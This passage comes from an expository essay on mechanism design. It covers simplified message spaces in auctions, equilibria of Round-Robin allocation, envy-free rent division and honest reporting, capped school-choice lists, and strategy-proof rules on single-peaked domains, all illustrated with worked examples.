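Paul Milgrom, an economist who has designed auctions for radio licences, reached a similar position by considering the problem of long messages. In his lecture *The Promise and Problems of (Auction) Market Design* (2009), he points out that one American spectrum auction offered 1,132 licences, so a full report of what every combination is worth to a bidder would contain 2 to the power of 1,132 numbers. No one can send such a report, so the designer has to shorten it. But removing messages can change the equilibria. Some disappear because people can no longer send the messages they require, and new ones can appear because a deviation that used to be profitable is no longer available.

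Milgrom (2008), in *Simplified Mechanisms with an Application to Sponsored-Search Auctions*, gives a condition under which no new ones appear. A simplification restricts each person's messages to a smaller set and leaves the outcome rule unchanged. It is tight if every equilibrium of the simplified mechanism is also an equilibrium of the original one. It satisfies outcome closure if, whenever everybody else sends restricted messages, a person can do as well with a restricted message as with any other. In the notation of Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2011), in *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design*, Xᵢ is person i's full message set and X̂ᵢ the restricted one. Outcome closure requires that, for every type of person i, all restricted messages x̂₋ᵢ of the others and every xᵢ in Xᵢ, there is an x̂ᵢ in X̂ᵢ with

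uᵢ(x̂ᵢ, x̂₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ, x̂₋ᵢ).

Outcome closure implies tightness. Let x̂ be an equilibrium of the simplified mechanism, and suppose it is not an equilibrium of the original. Then some person i has a message xᵢ′ in the full set that gives them more than x̂ᵢ does. By outcome closure, some message in the restricted set gives them at least as much as xᵢ′ does, and so more than x̂ᵢ. This contradicts the assumption that x̂ is an equilibrium of the simplified mechanism.

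Milgrom's own version requires only that a restricted message can closely approximate any outcome, and it also covers approximate equilibria. Eduardo Perez proved a converse in 2009, showing that if outcome closure fails, there are continuous preferences for which the simplified mechanism has an equilibrium that the original lacks.

Rent division satisfies the approximate condition. By a lemma in Velez's paper, if a person can get a room at some rent by reporting a preference from U, they can get the same room for at most a cent more with a quasi-linear report. Restricting an envy-free rule on U to quasi-linear reports therefore adds no limit equilibrium outcomes. With three or more roommates, the restriction can also remove inefficient outcomes that some envy-free rules have in equilibrium on all of U.

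Milgrom also gives the example of the American programme that matches doctors to hospitals for training. Hospitals rank individual doctors, although a hospital might care about the mix of people it gets. A hospital loses nothing strategically by this, because it can still get any group it could have obtained with a richer report if it puts those doctors at the top of its list.

Restricting what people may report can improve the result, as in search advertising. Suppose a search engine sells two positions, each at the highest losing bid for it. One advertiser values the top position at 10 dollars and the lower one at 5, and another values them at 8 and 4. If they can bid on each position separately, the first can bid 10 for the top and nothing for the lower one, while the second bids nothing for the top and 4 for the lower one. Each then gets a position for free, and the second won't compete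 for the top because it would have to pay 10 dollars. If each advertiser can make only one bid, which counts for both positions, the second has to bid something to get the lower position, and that bid sets the price of the top one. The restriction eliminates the equilibria with no revenue and adds no new ones. But Dütting and colleagues show that revenue can still be arbitrarily small compared with what honest bidding in a standard auction would bring in.

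### Keeping the good equilibria

A tight simplification can lose good equilibria, and Dütting and colleagues give examples that have no equilibrium of the kind they study. They therefore add a second property, calling a simplification total if, for every equilibrium of the original mechanism, it has one with the same outcome and payments. A simplification that is both tight and total has the same set of equilibrium outcomes as the original.

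The main examples come from auctions in which people bid on bundles of items. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction allocates the items to maximize the sum of the winning bids and charges each bidder the loss that their presence causes the others. Bidding one's true value on every bundle is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. The simplified auction accepts bids only on a chosen collection of bundles and assigns any other bundle the bidder's highest bid on an accepted bundle inside it.

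With three or more bidders, this simplification is tight exactly when the collection is a quasi-field. A quasi-field contains the empty bundle, the bundle of all remaining items for each bundle in it, and the union of any two of its bundles that share no items. An example shows why the remaining items matter. Items A, B and C are for sale, and the auction admits bids only on A and on all three together. Vera bids 3 dollars on A. Will values B and C at 2 dollars as a pair, but he can only bid that amount on all three items. He loses to Vera, and B and C stay unsold. This is an equilibrium under the restriction, but in the full auction Will would bid on B and C and get them for free. If the designer also admits bids on B and C as a pair, the collection is a quasi-field and Will can win them.

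When there are several quasi-fields to choose from, bidders can disagree about which to use. In an example by Dütting and colleagues, three bidders compete for three items, A, B and C. If the quasi-field separates A from the pair B and C, two bidders gain 3 and 2 dollars and the seller earns 1. If it separates B from the pair A and C, one of those two gains only 1 dollar, the other gets nothing, the third bidder gains 1 and the seller earns 3. The designer chooses between these outcomes by choosing which bundles are admissible. In the full auction, bidders who can't bid on every bundle would have to coordinate on one of the outcomes themselves.

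Dütting and colleagues prove that when bidders know each other's values, letting each of n bidders bid on only n bundles of their choice is a tight and total simplification for Nash equilibria. With ten bidders, ten bids each would be enough for the 1,132 licences. This is plausible because the only bids that affect the result are each bidder's bid on the bundle they win and their bids on the bundles they would win if one of the other n − 1 bidders were absent. These last bids determine what the other bidders pay.

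### Taking turns without money

In rent division and auctions, money can compensate for differences, and the argument is harder to make without it. In Round-Robin, each person submits a ranking of the items, and people then take turns receiving their highest-ranked remaining item until none are left. If everyone reports honestly and values are additive (a bundle is worth the sum of its items), the allocation is envy-free up to one good (EF1), meaning that any envy would vanish if one suitable item were removed from the envied bundle.

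People can gain by lying in Round-Robin. Nadia picks first and values three items, a, b and c, at 6, 5 and 4, while Omar values them at 1, 6 and 5. If both are honest, Nadia gets a and c, worth 10. If she ranks b first, Omar takes c and she gets a and b, worth 11. Omar can prevent this by submitting Nadia's honest ranking, a, then b, then c. If Nadia then takes b first, he takes a, and she ends up with 9. It is an equilibrium for both to submit this ranking, although Omar values a least, and they get the same items as under honest reports. With any number of people who have additive values, it is an equilibrium for everyone to submit the order in which the items would have been picked under honest reports, called the bluff profile. So Round-Robin always has at least one equilibrium that is EF1.

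Some fairness guarantees for honest reports also hold in every equilibrium, as Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2021) point out in *Allocating Indivisible Goods to Strategic Agents*. If an honest report secures a person a certain value whatever the others do, no equilibrium can leave them with less, because they could switch to honesty. This argument doesn't generally extend to envy, because a switch to honesty also changes what the others get. With two people and additive values, however, being free of envy is the same as having at least half of the total value, so a version of the argument works and every equilibrium is EF1.

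The 2021 paper also had a theorem that this holds for any number of people, but the theorem was wrong. *Revisiting the Fairness of Pure Nash Equilibria of Round-Robin* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with three people and eight items. Lea, Mina and Noor pick in that order. Lea and Noor value all items equally, so any ranking is a best response for them. Mina values three of the items at 8, three at 5 and two at 2. In the equilibrium, Lea gets the three items that Mina values at 8, and Mina gets the three she values at 5. Mina values her own bundle at 15 and Lea's at 16 even after one item is removed from it. Mina could get an item worth 8 by changing her ranking, but given Lea's and Noor's rankings, she would then lose too many of the items worth 5 to be better off.

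Every equilibrium still satisfies a weaker guarantee called ½-EF1, under which each person values their own bundle at least half as much as any other bundle without its best item. Adding one suitable item from the others' bundles would also bring each person up to an equal share of the total. Amanatidis and colleagues construct further equilibria, with ever more people and items, in which the ratio approaches two thirds. The best possible guarantee therefore lies between a half and two thirds, but its exact value is an open question.

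If values are not additive, a ranking of single items may be unable to describe a person's preferences. *Round-Robin Beyond Additive Agents* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2023) studies submodular values, under which an item adds less to a bundle the more the bundle already contains. What somebody wants next then depends on what they have, so it is unclear what an honest ranking would be. One of the paper's examples has two people and four items. Each item alone is worth 2 to either person, and each pair is worth 3 or 4. Whenever the items are split into two pairs, one person has a pair worth 3 and the other a pair worth 4. The person with 3 can always get 4 by changing their ranking, so there is no equilibrium. In an α-approximate equilibrium, everybody already has at least a fraction α of what their best deviation would give them. This example has no such equilibrium with α above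 ¾.

The bluff profile can be adapted to submodular values, where it is always at least a ½-approximate equilibrium. Amanatidis and colleagues also bound the envy in any approximate equilibrium. They cover cancelable values too, which include additive values. If a person's values are cancelable, adding the same item to two bundles never reverses their preference between them.

| True values | Exact equilibrium | Guarantee by true values |
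|---|---|---|
| Additive, two people | always exists | EF1 at every equilibrium |
| Additive, three or more | always exists | ½-EF1 at every equilibrium |
| Cancelable and subadditive (no bundle is worth more than its parts) | always exists | α/2-EF1 at every α-approximate equilibrium |
| Submodular | may not exist | α/3-EF1 at every α-approximate equilibrium |

These results partly support the view. People whose preferences a ranking cannot express still get some protection from envy if they are close to an equilibrium. But this guarantee is much weaker than the one for rent, and with submodular values an equilibrium may not exist. Asking for full valuations may not help. As Amanatidis and colleagues observe, a mechanism that derived each person's ranking from that person's valuation alone would be essentially the same as one that asks for rankings.

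### What the players have to know

Marta's entry of 600, 550 and 350 dollars was good because she knew what her roommates would enter. If they had entered the same amounts, all surpluses would have been zero, and she might have got the middle room at 550, for a utility of −75 after her penalty for going over 500. With her indifference list, her utility would never have fallen below −29. So the entry that serves her best against known reports is a poor choice if she has to guess them.

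The theorem on quasi-linear reports assumes that people know each other's preferences. For private preferences, Velez cites work on the two-person case, where dividing the rent amounts to allocating a single object. If the two people's values are independent draws from the same distribution, some mechanism is efficient, makes honesty an equilibrium and leaves nobody worse off for taking part. The efficiency result no longer holds for more general patterns of information.

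Milgrom's theorem does carry over to private types if Nash equilibrium is replaced by a natural counterpart, ex-post equilibrium, in which each person's strategy depends only on their own type and remains a best response whatever the others' types are. Dütting and colleagues show by the same proof that outcome closure still implies tightness. Tightness guarantees that no equilibria are added, but this is of little use if none remain. In the advertising auction with one bid per advertiser, they prove that an efficient ex-post equilibrium exists only if there are at most two advertisers or at most one position. The simplified VCG auction scales an advertiser's single bid by an assumed click rate for each position. With three or more advertisers and at least two positions, it has an efficient ex-post equilibrium exactly when the assumed rates are the ones that determine the advertisers' true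 values, which means that advertisers must be able to report their true preferences.

This is strong evidence against the view in its general form, though it comes from one kind of auction and a demanding notion of equilibrium. Similarly, bids on n bundles are enough if bidders know each other's values, but with private values an efficient equilibrium may require bids on every bundle. Under the quasi-field restriction, bidding one's true values on the admissible bundles is a dominant strategy even when values are private, and afterwards no bidder wishes they could have sent a message that the designer excluded. However, the items may not go to those who value them most.

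Even a person with full information has to work out what to report. In Round-Robin, finding a best response is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every case with many people, although the problem is manageable when the number of people is small and fixed. In rent division and similar problems, a larger group does not remove the incentive to misreport. Andersson and colleagues show that copying the whole problem many times leaves each person's possible gain from manipulation unchanged.

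Finally, everybody has to report strategically. If Marta sincerely enters 700, 500 and 300 dollars, neither of her roommates can gain by changing their own entries. She may then get the large room at 700 dollars, and nothing her roommates do strategically will prevent this.

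## The view that people must be able to tell the truth

In December 2016, a Spliddit user wrote that the rent calculator "did not work in my case". The calculator had no field for a maximum rent, and it had recommended a room that cost too much for the user, who was "the guy with the most tight" budget in the flat. Procaccia and colleagues quote the message as representative of those that users sent.

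This user asked how to tell the website about the budget so that the calculation would take it into account. If a report is only a message, entering different room values was an easy remedy, but the user didn't ask how to do that. Velez thinks designers should take such requests at face value.

### What a designer owes an honest participant

Velez's argument starts from the reason designers like direct mechanisms, which is that people find it easy to say what a room is worth to them, because the question has a true answer and they know it. An abstract message, by contrast, has no meaning to them until they understand the game. Spliddit relied on this when it explained envy-freeness in plain words and demonstrated that a user who answers truthfully should get a share no worse than anyone else's.

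On this view, the designer in effect promises each user that answering truthfully will get them a share that leaves them envying no one. Some users will take the questions at face value and answer honestly, even if they could gain by doing otherwise. A designer who benefits from their trust should keep the promise, which Velez describes as a "fiduciary duty". The admissible reports must therefore be detailed enough for the designer to keep it. It is not enough that a group of skilled strategists would reach a fair allocation.

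A rich enough domain lets people avoid envy by telling the truth, without any assumption about the others. Suppose Marta's preference, earmark included, is in D and she reports it. The rule picks an allocation that is envy-free according to the reports. Since her report is true, she envies nobody, even if both her roommates are lying. She doesn't need to know what they value or what they will enter, as she would under the equilibrium theorem for quasi-linear reports.

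Even with this guarantee, Marta might have done still better by lying. Only a strategy-proof rule would exclude that, and some economists, including Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez in their work on school choice, recommend such rules to protect people who don't strategise. No envy-free rule for rent is strategy-proof, so the remaining protection is Velez's demand on D.

Velez concedes that the demand cannot be met in full. Nobody can write down an arbitrary preference from U, and if all of U were allowed, a computer might not find the allocation quickly and the good equilibrium properties would disappear. Velez therefore asks only that the domain cover the common phenomena people have complained about, which for rent means budgets. A tenant who finds it a little hard to pay more than 500 dollars and much harder to pay more than 600 still cannot report that exactly if the website allows only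 one earmark. The designer must judge how much such a tenant loses, which depends on how far the nearest admissible report is from the truth and how strongly the difference affects the outcome.

### How many people answer honestly

The argument would matter little in practice if everybody lied whenever it benefited them. As evidence that they don't, Velez cites a laboratory experiment by Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*. Each participant thought of a number from one to six, rolled a die in private, and reported whether the two matched. A "yes" earned 1, 5, 20 or 50 dollars, depending on the group, and a "no" earned nothing. Nobody could expose a lie, because the number existed only in the participant's head. If all 75 people in a group were honest, about 16.7% would say yes.

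In a second version, a "yes" also deprived another participant of the prize. In a third, people simply reported what they had rolled, and a five won the prize. The last column of the table is calculated from the first version by subtracting 16.7% from the share of "yes" reports and dividing the result by the 83.3% of people who can be expected to have missed.

| Prize | "Yes", number only in the mind | "Yes", another person loses the prize | Reported a five | Implied share of liars among those who missed (first version) |
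|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 32% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| $5 | 47% | 29% | 29% | 36% |
| $20 | 41% | 49% | 33% | 29% |
| $50 | 49% | 49% | 23% | 39% |

Even with 50 dollars at stake and no risk, about six in ten of the people who could gain by lying told the truth, which is a large group for a designer to ignore.

Velez describes such people as truthful independently of the incentives, but the experiment supports this less well, because lying increased with the prize when nobody could find out. Kajackaite and Gneezy explain this with a simple model in which each person has a private cost of lying and lies once the gain exceeds it. When they asked a seminar audience of over 100 people, all but one said they would lie if the benefit were large enough. A lower rent can be worth more than 50 dollars every month. But the gain from saying "yes" was obvious in the experiment, while a roommate who wants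 to profit from a false room value has to work out which value to report, and needs to know roughly what the others will enter. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more. Kajackaite and Gneezy also mention an earlier study in which a sample of the German population tossed coins at home and reported the results by telephone, with very little cheating. They do not explain why their own students behaved differently.

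Self-interest, as well as conscience, is a reason to expect honest reports. Under an envy-free rule, no report has a better worst case than an honest one, and Velez adds that every other report has a worse worst case when true and admissible preferences are both quasi-linear. A very cautious roommate who knows nothing about the others will therefore report the truth, provided it is in D.

### What richer reports can achieve

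Another argument for a large D concerns the total value a mechanism can create. Benisch, Sadeh and Sandholm (2008), in *A Theory of Expressiveness in Mechanisms*, measure expressiveness by counting the different effects a person can have on the outcome. If the other people's strategies are fixed, each message the person might send leads to a list of outcomes, one for each combination of types the others might have. This list is an impact vector. The person's maximum impact dimension is the largest number of different impact vectors that any strategies of the others let them choose between.

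For example, Iris and Hugo share a flat with a large and a small room. Iris values the large room at 100, 500 or 900 dollars more than the small one, and Hugo values it at 300 or 700 dollars more. All six combinations are equally likely. The designer wants to give the large room to whoever values it more, and Hugo can report his figure exactly.

| Impact vectors open to Iris | Best rule | Expected extra value of the large room to its occupant |
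|---|---|---|
| 1 | Iris gets it if Hugo's figure is 300, otherwise Hugo does | $600 |
| 2 | Iris can also claim it whatever Hugo's figure is | $633 |
| 3 | Iris can also decline it whatever Hugo's figure is | $667 |

With one impact vector, the rule treats all three types of Iris alike. With a second, she can take the room when it is worth 900 dollars more to her, and with a third, she can leave it to Hugo when it is worth only 100 dollars more. A fourth would add nothing, because three already give the best outcome for every combination of types.

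Benisch and colleagues prove that, for any probability distribution over preferences, the best attainable expected welfare strictly rises with each added impact vector until it reaches full efficiency. As in the example, if the best rule with the current number of impact vectors is not fully efficient, some type of the person gets the wrong outcome against some type of the others. The designer can add an impact vector for that type that picks the best outcome in every case. This leaves the other types unaffected, so expected welfare rises. In some settings, a small increase in expressiveness makes an arbitrarily large difference to the best attainable expected welfare.

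Benisch and colleagues applied the idea to search advertising in *Methodology for Designing Reasonably Expressive Mechanisms with Application to Ad Auctions* (2009). They prove that the standard auction, which takes one bid per advertiser, can be arbitrarily inefficient because some advertisers care mostly about being at the top of the page and others do not. In their simulations, allowing one extra bid for the premium positions removed almost all of this inefficiency.

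These results help an honest participant less than they seem to. Iris needs three messages, but they could be called red, green and blue, and she would have to know which one to send. The measure counts distinctions, whether or not a message truly describes anything. The theorem also concerns the best possible outcome. Dütting and colleagues object that Benisch and colleagues largely leave out equilibrium. The exception is a mechanism that attains the maximum in one particular equilibrium, but it may also have bad equilibria, as the search auction with a separate bid for each position does.

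### Lists that are too short for the truth

School choice provides a cleaner test of the view, because many cities assign pupils by deferred acceptance, under which honesty is a dominant strategy unless the designer limits how many schools students may list. Each student submits a ranked list of schools and applies to the first one. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists, and schools compare them with those they already hold. The procedure ends when no school rejects anybody. Because seats remain provisional, a student loses nothing by trying an unlikely school first. If it rejects them, they compete for their second choice on the same terms as if they had put it first.

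This changes if students can list only k schools. *Constrained School Choice* (Haeringer and Klijn, 2008) gives an example with four students and three schools. Dario and Pia both rank North first, Park second and River third. Elif ranks Park first, then North, then River, and Yusuf ranks Park first, then River, then North.

| School | Seats | Priority, highest first |
|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | Elif, Dario, Pia, Yusuf |
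| Park | 2 | Pia, Yusuf, Elif, Dario |
| River | 1 | Yusuf, Elif, Dario, Pia |

With full and honest lists, North first keeps Dario and rejects Pia. Pia then applies to Park and displaces Elif, who applies to North and displaces Dario. Park rejects him too, and he ends up at River. If each student lists only their two favourite schools, the same rejections follow, but Dario's list ends after Park, so he has no school and the seat at River stays empty.

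Dario should have listed River, but he had no safe way to choose which school to leave out. Listing North and River would have worked here. But if Elif puts North first and Yusuf puts River first, both schools reject Dario, and Park would have had a seat for him. Listing Park and River is a poor choice if nobody else applies to North. None of his lists is best whatever the others do, so he has no dominant strategy.

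A cap of k makes D the set of rankings with at most k acceptable schools. The capped mechanism is strategy-proof for students whose true preferences are in D, since they can report the truth and cannot gain by reporting anything else. This does not help Dario, whose true preference is outside D. However, Haeringer and Klijn prove that, whichever schools a student lists, ranking them out of their true order never helps and may do harm, and this applies to Dario too.

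Such caps were common when Haeringer and Klijn wrote. New York assigned more than 90,000 students a year to about 500 school programmes and let each student list up to 12. About a quarter of the students listed all 12. University applicants could list eight programmes in Spain and four in Hungary. Boston allowed no more than five schools until 2006 and then introduced deferred acceptance without a cap.

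When a form caps the number of schools a student may list, families can reach an equilibrium only by working out what all the other families will do. If the cap is one, a family that guesses wrong has no second school on its list. An analysis that looks only at equilibria misses this problem and finds little wrong with a cap. Haeringer and Klijn show that every Nash equilibrium under a cap is still an equilibrium when students may list more schools, so a cap is a tight simplification in Milgrom's sense. With a cap of one, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the stable assignments, in which no student has an unacceptable school, and no student prefers another school that has a free seat or has admitted somebody with a lower priority there. With longer lists, unstable equilibria can also appear, so judged by equilibria alone, the ideal form would have space for a single school.

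Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn (2009) ran a laboratory experiment, also published under the title *Constrained School Choice*, to see what people do with short lists. The participants were 864 students at two universities in Barcelona, in sessions of 36. Each session had 36 seats at seven schools, and participants earned up to 16 euros depending on the school they got. Everyone lived in the district of one school and had top priority there, so listing that school guaranteed a seat. Participants saw only their own payoffs and played once. Some could rank all seven schools and others only three. Anyone without a seat at the end received only the 3-euro participation fee. There was no second round to assign the remaining seats, because it would have made a bad list matter too little.

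Under deferred acceptance, the cap led more people to misreport. In most misreports, the person listed the safe district school although it was not among their three favourites. More students then ended up in their own district, which in a real city would mean more segregation. It also became more common for a student to prefer to their own school one that had a free seat or had taken somebody with a lower priority, which deferred acceptance is meant to prevent.

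Two findings cast some doubt on the view that people need to be able to tell the truth. Some participants misreported even when a full and honest list was their best strategy. Significantly fewer people chose a dominated strategy (one that another strategy never does worse than and sometimes beats) when lists were capped. Calsamiglia and colleagues suggest that the risk of having no school made people under the cap think harder. Alcalde-Unzu, Klijn and Vorsatz (2023), in *Constrained school choice*, likewise find that a model of noisy best responses describes behaviour under constrained lists well. People can evidently strategise when they have to, but their lists are then less informative, and some of them make mistakes about where to apply that a full list would have prevented.

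### Honest and strategic people in the same flat

Velez raises an objection to his own paper on soft budgets. The argument for a larger domain is based on people who answer honestly, but the theorems about that domain assume that everybody manipulates. If some roommates are honest and others strategic, neither the simple guarantee for honest people nor the equilibrium theorem is enough to predict the outcome.

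The 2012 paper on sincere and sophisticated players answers this. Let T be the set of honest people and S the set of strategic ones, and let F(u) again be the allocations that are envy-free by everyone's true preferences. Under any envy-free rule, the limit Nash equilibrium outcomes of the game among the members of S are, in terms of everyone's welfare, the allocations z in F(u) for which

no z′ in F(u) is at least as good as z for everyone in S and better for someone in S.

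The outcome is still envy-free and efficient under people's true preferences. Honest people get at least what they would get in the allocation in F(u) that is worst for them, and strategic people get the rest.

Velez illustrates this with three roommates, here named Rafi, Sanna and Petra, who share a rent of 1,200 dollars. Rafi values the first room at 500 dollars, Sanna values the second at 600 and Petra values the third at 700. Each values the other two rooms at 400. In every envy-free allocation, each gets their favourite room, so only the rents can vary. The no-envy inequalities give the following rents for Petra.

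| Who is honest | Petra's rent in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $300 to $600 |
| Petra | $533 to $600 |
| Petra and Rafi | $567 |
| Petra and Sanna | $533 |

If Petra is honest, no envy-free rule can charge her more than 600 dollars, because at that rent the other two rooms cost 300 each and she is indifferent between all three. But if Rafi and Sanna know she is honest, they can choose their entries to bring her rent close to 600 dollars. By being honest, she also gives up any chance of paying 300.

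Whether a person loses by committing to honesty depends on which equilibrium they would expect if they were strategic. Velez compares a person's worst equilibrium when strategic with their worst when honest, and finds them equally good for that person as long as somebody else in the group is strategic. Someone who expects the worst equilibrium therefore loses nothing by committing to the truth. For almost all combinations of preferences, a person's best equilibrium is strictly better when they are strategic, so someone who expects the best equilibrium would not commit.

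This holds even under a rule that makes telling the truth a dominant strategy for one person. Suppose the arbitrator who divides Ann and Bob's company always picks the envy-free allocation that is best for Ann according to the reports. If she reports more than Bob, she gets the company and pays him half of his report. Whatever Bob reports, she can't gain by misstating her value of 1.2 million dollars. But if Bob knows that she will report it, he can claim that the company is worth almost as much to him, and she pays nearly 600,000 dollars. If both instead settle on reports near 1 million, she pays about 500,000.

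The result assumes that the strategic people know who is honest and what everybody's preferences are, although the designer need not know either. Roommates may know each other that well, but thousands of families applying to schools do not. The true preferences must also be ones that can be encoded in D. Velez shows that the result extends from quasi-linear reports to reports with soft budgets, as long as there is an upper limit on the penalty people may claim for exceeding their budgets.

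Marta's flat shows why this condition is needed. If she reports honestly, her guaranteed minimum utility ought to be zero, which every truly envy-free allocation gives her, but reporting her sincere room values can leave her with −100. If the website also accepted her earmark and her r, an honest report would guarantee her that minimum.

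## The view that good rules need a narrow domain

A website that accepts Marta's earmark lets her avoid envy by telling the truth, but she might still do better by lying. Some designers want a stronger guarantee that nobody can do better by lying, whatever the others report. They argue for a small D because, on large domains, the only rules that provide this guarantee are ones few people would accept.

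### Voting with and without single peaks

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved the theorem behind this view. If D contains every ranking of the alternatives, and a strategy-proof rule can select at least three alternatives, then the rule is a dictatorship. It always selects one particular person's favorite among the alternatives it can select, whatever the others report. The theorem does not apply to majority voting between two alternatives, but it does apply to the vote by Ida, Jon and Kim, whose ballots could form a cycle.

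One step of the proof shows how it depends on the domain. On the full domain, a strategy-proof rule never selects an alternative if everyone prefers another one that the rule can select. Dora and Felix use such a rule to set their office thermostat to 18, 20 or 22 degrees. Suppose Dora ranks 18 over 22 over 20 and that, given her report, Felix can bring about 18 or 20 but never 22. If he ranks 22 over 20 over 18, the rule must select 20, the best he can reach. But both of them prefer 22 to 20, so Felix's options cannot be exactly 18 and 20. Similar steps show that he can bring about either only Dora's favourite or any of the three temperatures.

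This step needs somebody who likes 18 degrees best and 20 least. If D contains only single-peaked rankings, nobody can report such a preference and the proof fails. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 which rules this restriction makes possible. One of them sets the thermostat to the median of Dora's favourite, Felix's favourite and a fixed ballot at 20 degrees. If Dora wants 18 and Felix wants 22, the result is 20. Felix can change it only by naming a temperature below 20, which would make the office colder when he wants it warmer. With n people, the designer can add n − 1 fixed ballots and choose where to put them.

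The result no longer holds if Dora really has the unusual ranking. Felix votes for 22, so if she names 18 she gets 20 degrees, her last choice, and if she names 22 she gets her second choice.

Other familiar restrictions on preferences are too weak to avoid dictatorship. In *A Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Public Good Economies*, Moreno and Moscoso study groups that choose how much of several public goods to provide. They assume that utility is continuous, increasing and concave, and still find that every strategy-proof mechanism is dictatorial.

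### Sharing ten hours of work

Yves Sprumont applied the idea to private shares in 1991. For example, three colleagues have to divide 10 hours of work. Gil would ideally work 2 hours, Hana 3 and Lucia 8. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2021), in *All sequential allotment rules are obviously strategy-proof*, explain why single-peaked preferences are plausible here. If the wage is fixed and people prefer balanced mixtures of income and leisure to extremes, each colleague has one ideal number of hours and likes other numbers less the further they are from it.

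Under Sprumont's uniform rule, people report only their ideal amounts. If these add up to more than 10 hours, each person gets the smaller of their ideal and a cap λ. If they add up to less than 10, each person gets the larger of their ideal and a floor λ. In both cases, λ is set so that the shares add up to 10. Here the ideals add up to 13, so λ is a cap, and 2 + 3 + λ = 10 gives λ = 5. The table shows what happens if Lucia reports something else.

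| Lucia reports | λ | Gil | Hana | Lucia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, or anything from 5 up | cap of 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | floor of 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 0, or anything up to 3.33 | floor of 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

She can get any amount between 3.33 and 5 hours, and reporting honestly gives her 5, the amount closest to 8. Sprumont proved that when preferences are single-peaked, no other rule is strategy-proof, efficient and independent of people's names.

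For a version with whole hours, Arribillaga and colleagues show that people don't even need to think about what the others might do. Suppose Hana, Gil and Lucia start with guarantees of 3, 3 and 4 hours, and each says whether they want more, less or exactly that. Hana wants exactly 3 and keeps them. Gil wants less and Lucia wants more, so one hour moves from him to her. Gil now has the 2 hours he wants, and nobody else wants to give up work, so Lucia ends up with 5. Asking for more could never leave her with less than 4 hours, which is the most she could have got without asking.

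Now suppose Lucia has a small child. A neighbour can look after the child while she works up to three and a half hours. If she works longer, she has to pay a childminder for the whole day, which is worth it only if she works about 8 hours. Her preference has two peaks, and she prefers 3.33 hours to 5. If she reports 8 hours, her overall favourite, the uniform rule gives her 5. If she reports 0, she gets 3.33, and Gil works 80 minutes longer than he wants to and Hana 20 minutes longer. In the step-by-step version, Lucia has no single true answer when asked whether she wants more or less than 4 hours, because she would like either.

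The form accepts only one ideal amount, which restricts what Lucia can write but doesn't change her preference. So the theorem applies to the group only if no one in it has a preference like hers. A designer who chooses a narrow D to obtain strategy-proofness has to defend the claim that the people who will use the rule have preferences in D.

### Richness conditions

Theorems of this kind usually assume that D is "rich" in a technical sense. To prove that a rule is or is not strategy-proof, one considers what happens when people switch between reports, so D must contain those reports. Without such an assumption, strategy-proofness may impose almost no constraint, as in the cake example where every admissible preference had its balanced cut in the middle.

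The weakest version, minimal richness, requires D to contain, for every alternative, a preference that ranks it first. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) uses a stronger condition for groups that must agree on an interval, such as a range of dates. Whenever Z does not lie between X and Y, D must contain a preference with its peak at X that ranks Y above Z. The set of all single-peaked preferences satisfies this condition but excludes Lucia's preferences, so a domain can be rich in the technical sense and still lack the expressive richness that Velez asks for.

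Several papers use richness to reverse Sprumont's question. They assume a good rule exists and work out which preferences D can contain. *On strategy-proofness and the salience of single-peakedness* (Chatterji, Massó and Serizawa, 2025) does this for divisible goods to which people have entitlements. It requires the rule to be strategy-proof and to depend only on people's ideal amounts. If the ideals don't add up to the total, all adjustments must go in the same direction, and nobody may end up worse off than with their entitlement.

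For example, suppose Gil and Hana divide 10 hours, and each is entitled to 5. Gil's ideal is 2 hours, and Hana reports an ideal of 7.

1. The ideals add up to 9, so nobody may get less than their ideal, and Hana gets between 7 and 8 hours. Suppose she got 7.5. The rule sees only her ideal, so it would also give 7.5 hours to somebody who likes 7 best but prefers 5 to 7.5, and who would then be worse off than with the entitlement. Hana must therefore get 7 hours and Gil 3.
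2. If Gil reports an ideal of 4 instead, the ideals add up to 11 and nobody may get more than their ideal. By the same reasoning, Gil gets exactly 4.
3. Gil can thus choose between 3 and 4 hours. Since honesty must be his best strategy, he has to like 3 hours at least as much as 4.

The richness condition guarantees that the domain includes the people in steps 1 and 2 who prefer 5 hours to a slightly wrong amount. Repeating the argument for other numbers shows that Gil must like amounts less and less as they move from his ideal to his entitlement, and must like everything beyond the entitlement less than the entitlement itself. His preference is otherwise unrestricted. Conversely, Chatterji and colleagues prove that a rule with all these properties exists for every domain of this kind. These conditions allow slightly more preferences than single-peakedness does, but they still exclude Lucia's.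 Her equal share is 3.33 hours, and she likes 5 hours less than that although 5 is closer to her ideal of 8.

Similar results exist for public decisions. According to *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026), Chatterji and Huaxia Zeng showed in 2023 that the domains on which strategy-proof rules depend only on people's favourites are essentially single-peaked. *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* (2026) covers alternatives that form a tree, such as stations on a branching railway line. It shows that a certain family of "extreme" rules is strategy-proof on a minimally rich domain exactly when the domain is single-peaked on the tree.

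Together these theorems are the strongest support for the view, because they imply that designers didn't arrive at single-peakedness by chance. But they mostly concern rules that use only people's favourites. Chatterji and colleagues defend this requirement mainly by arguing that rules using more detailed information are intractable to analyse with several goods. That is a good reason for theorists to start with the simpler rules, but it is weaker grounds for telling a designer that nothing else can work.

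### Dividing coffee and tea

Economists have found no restriction for trade in divisible goods that is as natural as single-peakedness. Suppose Clara and Emil divide 10 kilos of coffee and 10 kilos of tea. Each has a linear preference, meaning that every kilo of a good is worth the same to them however much they have. Clara places 80% of the total value on the coffee, and Emil places 60% on it.

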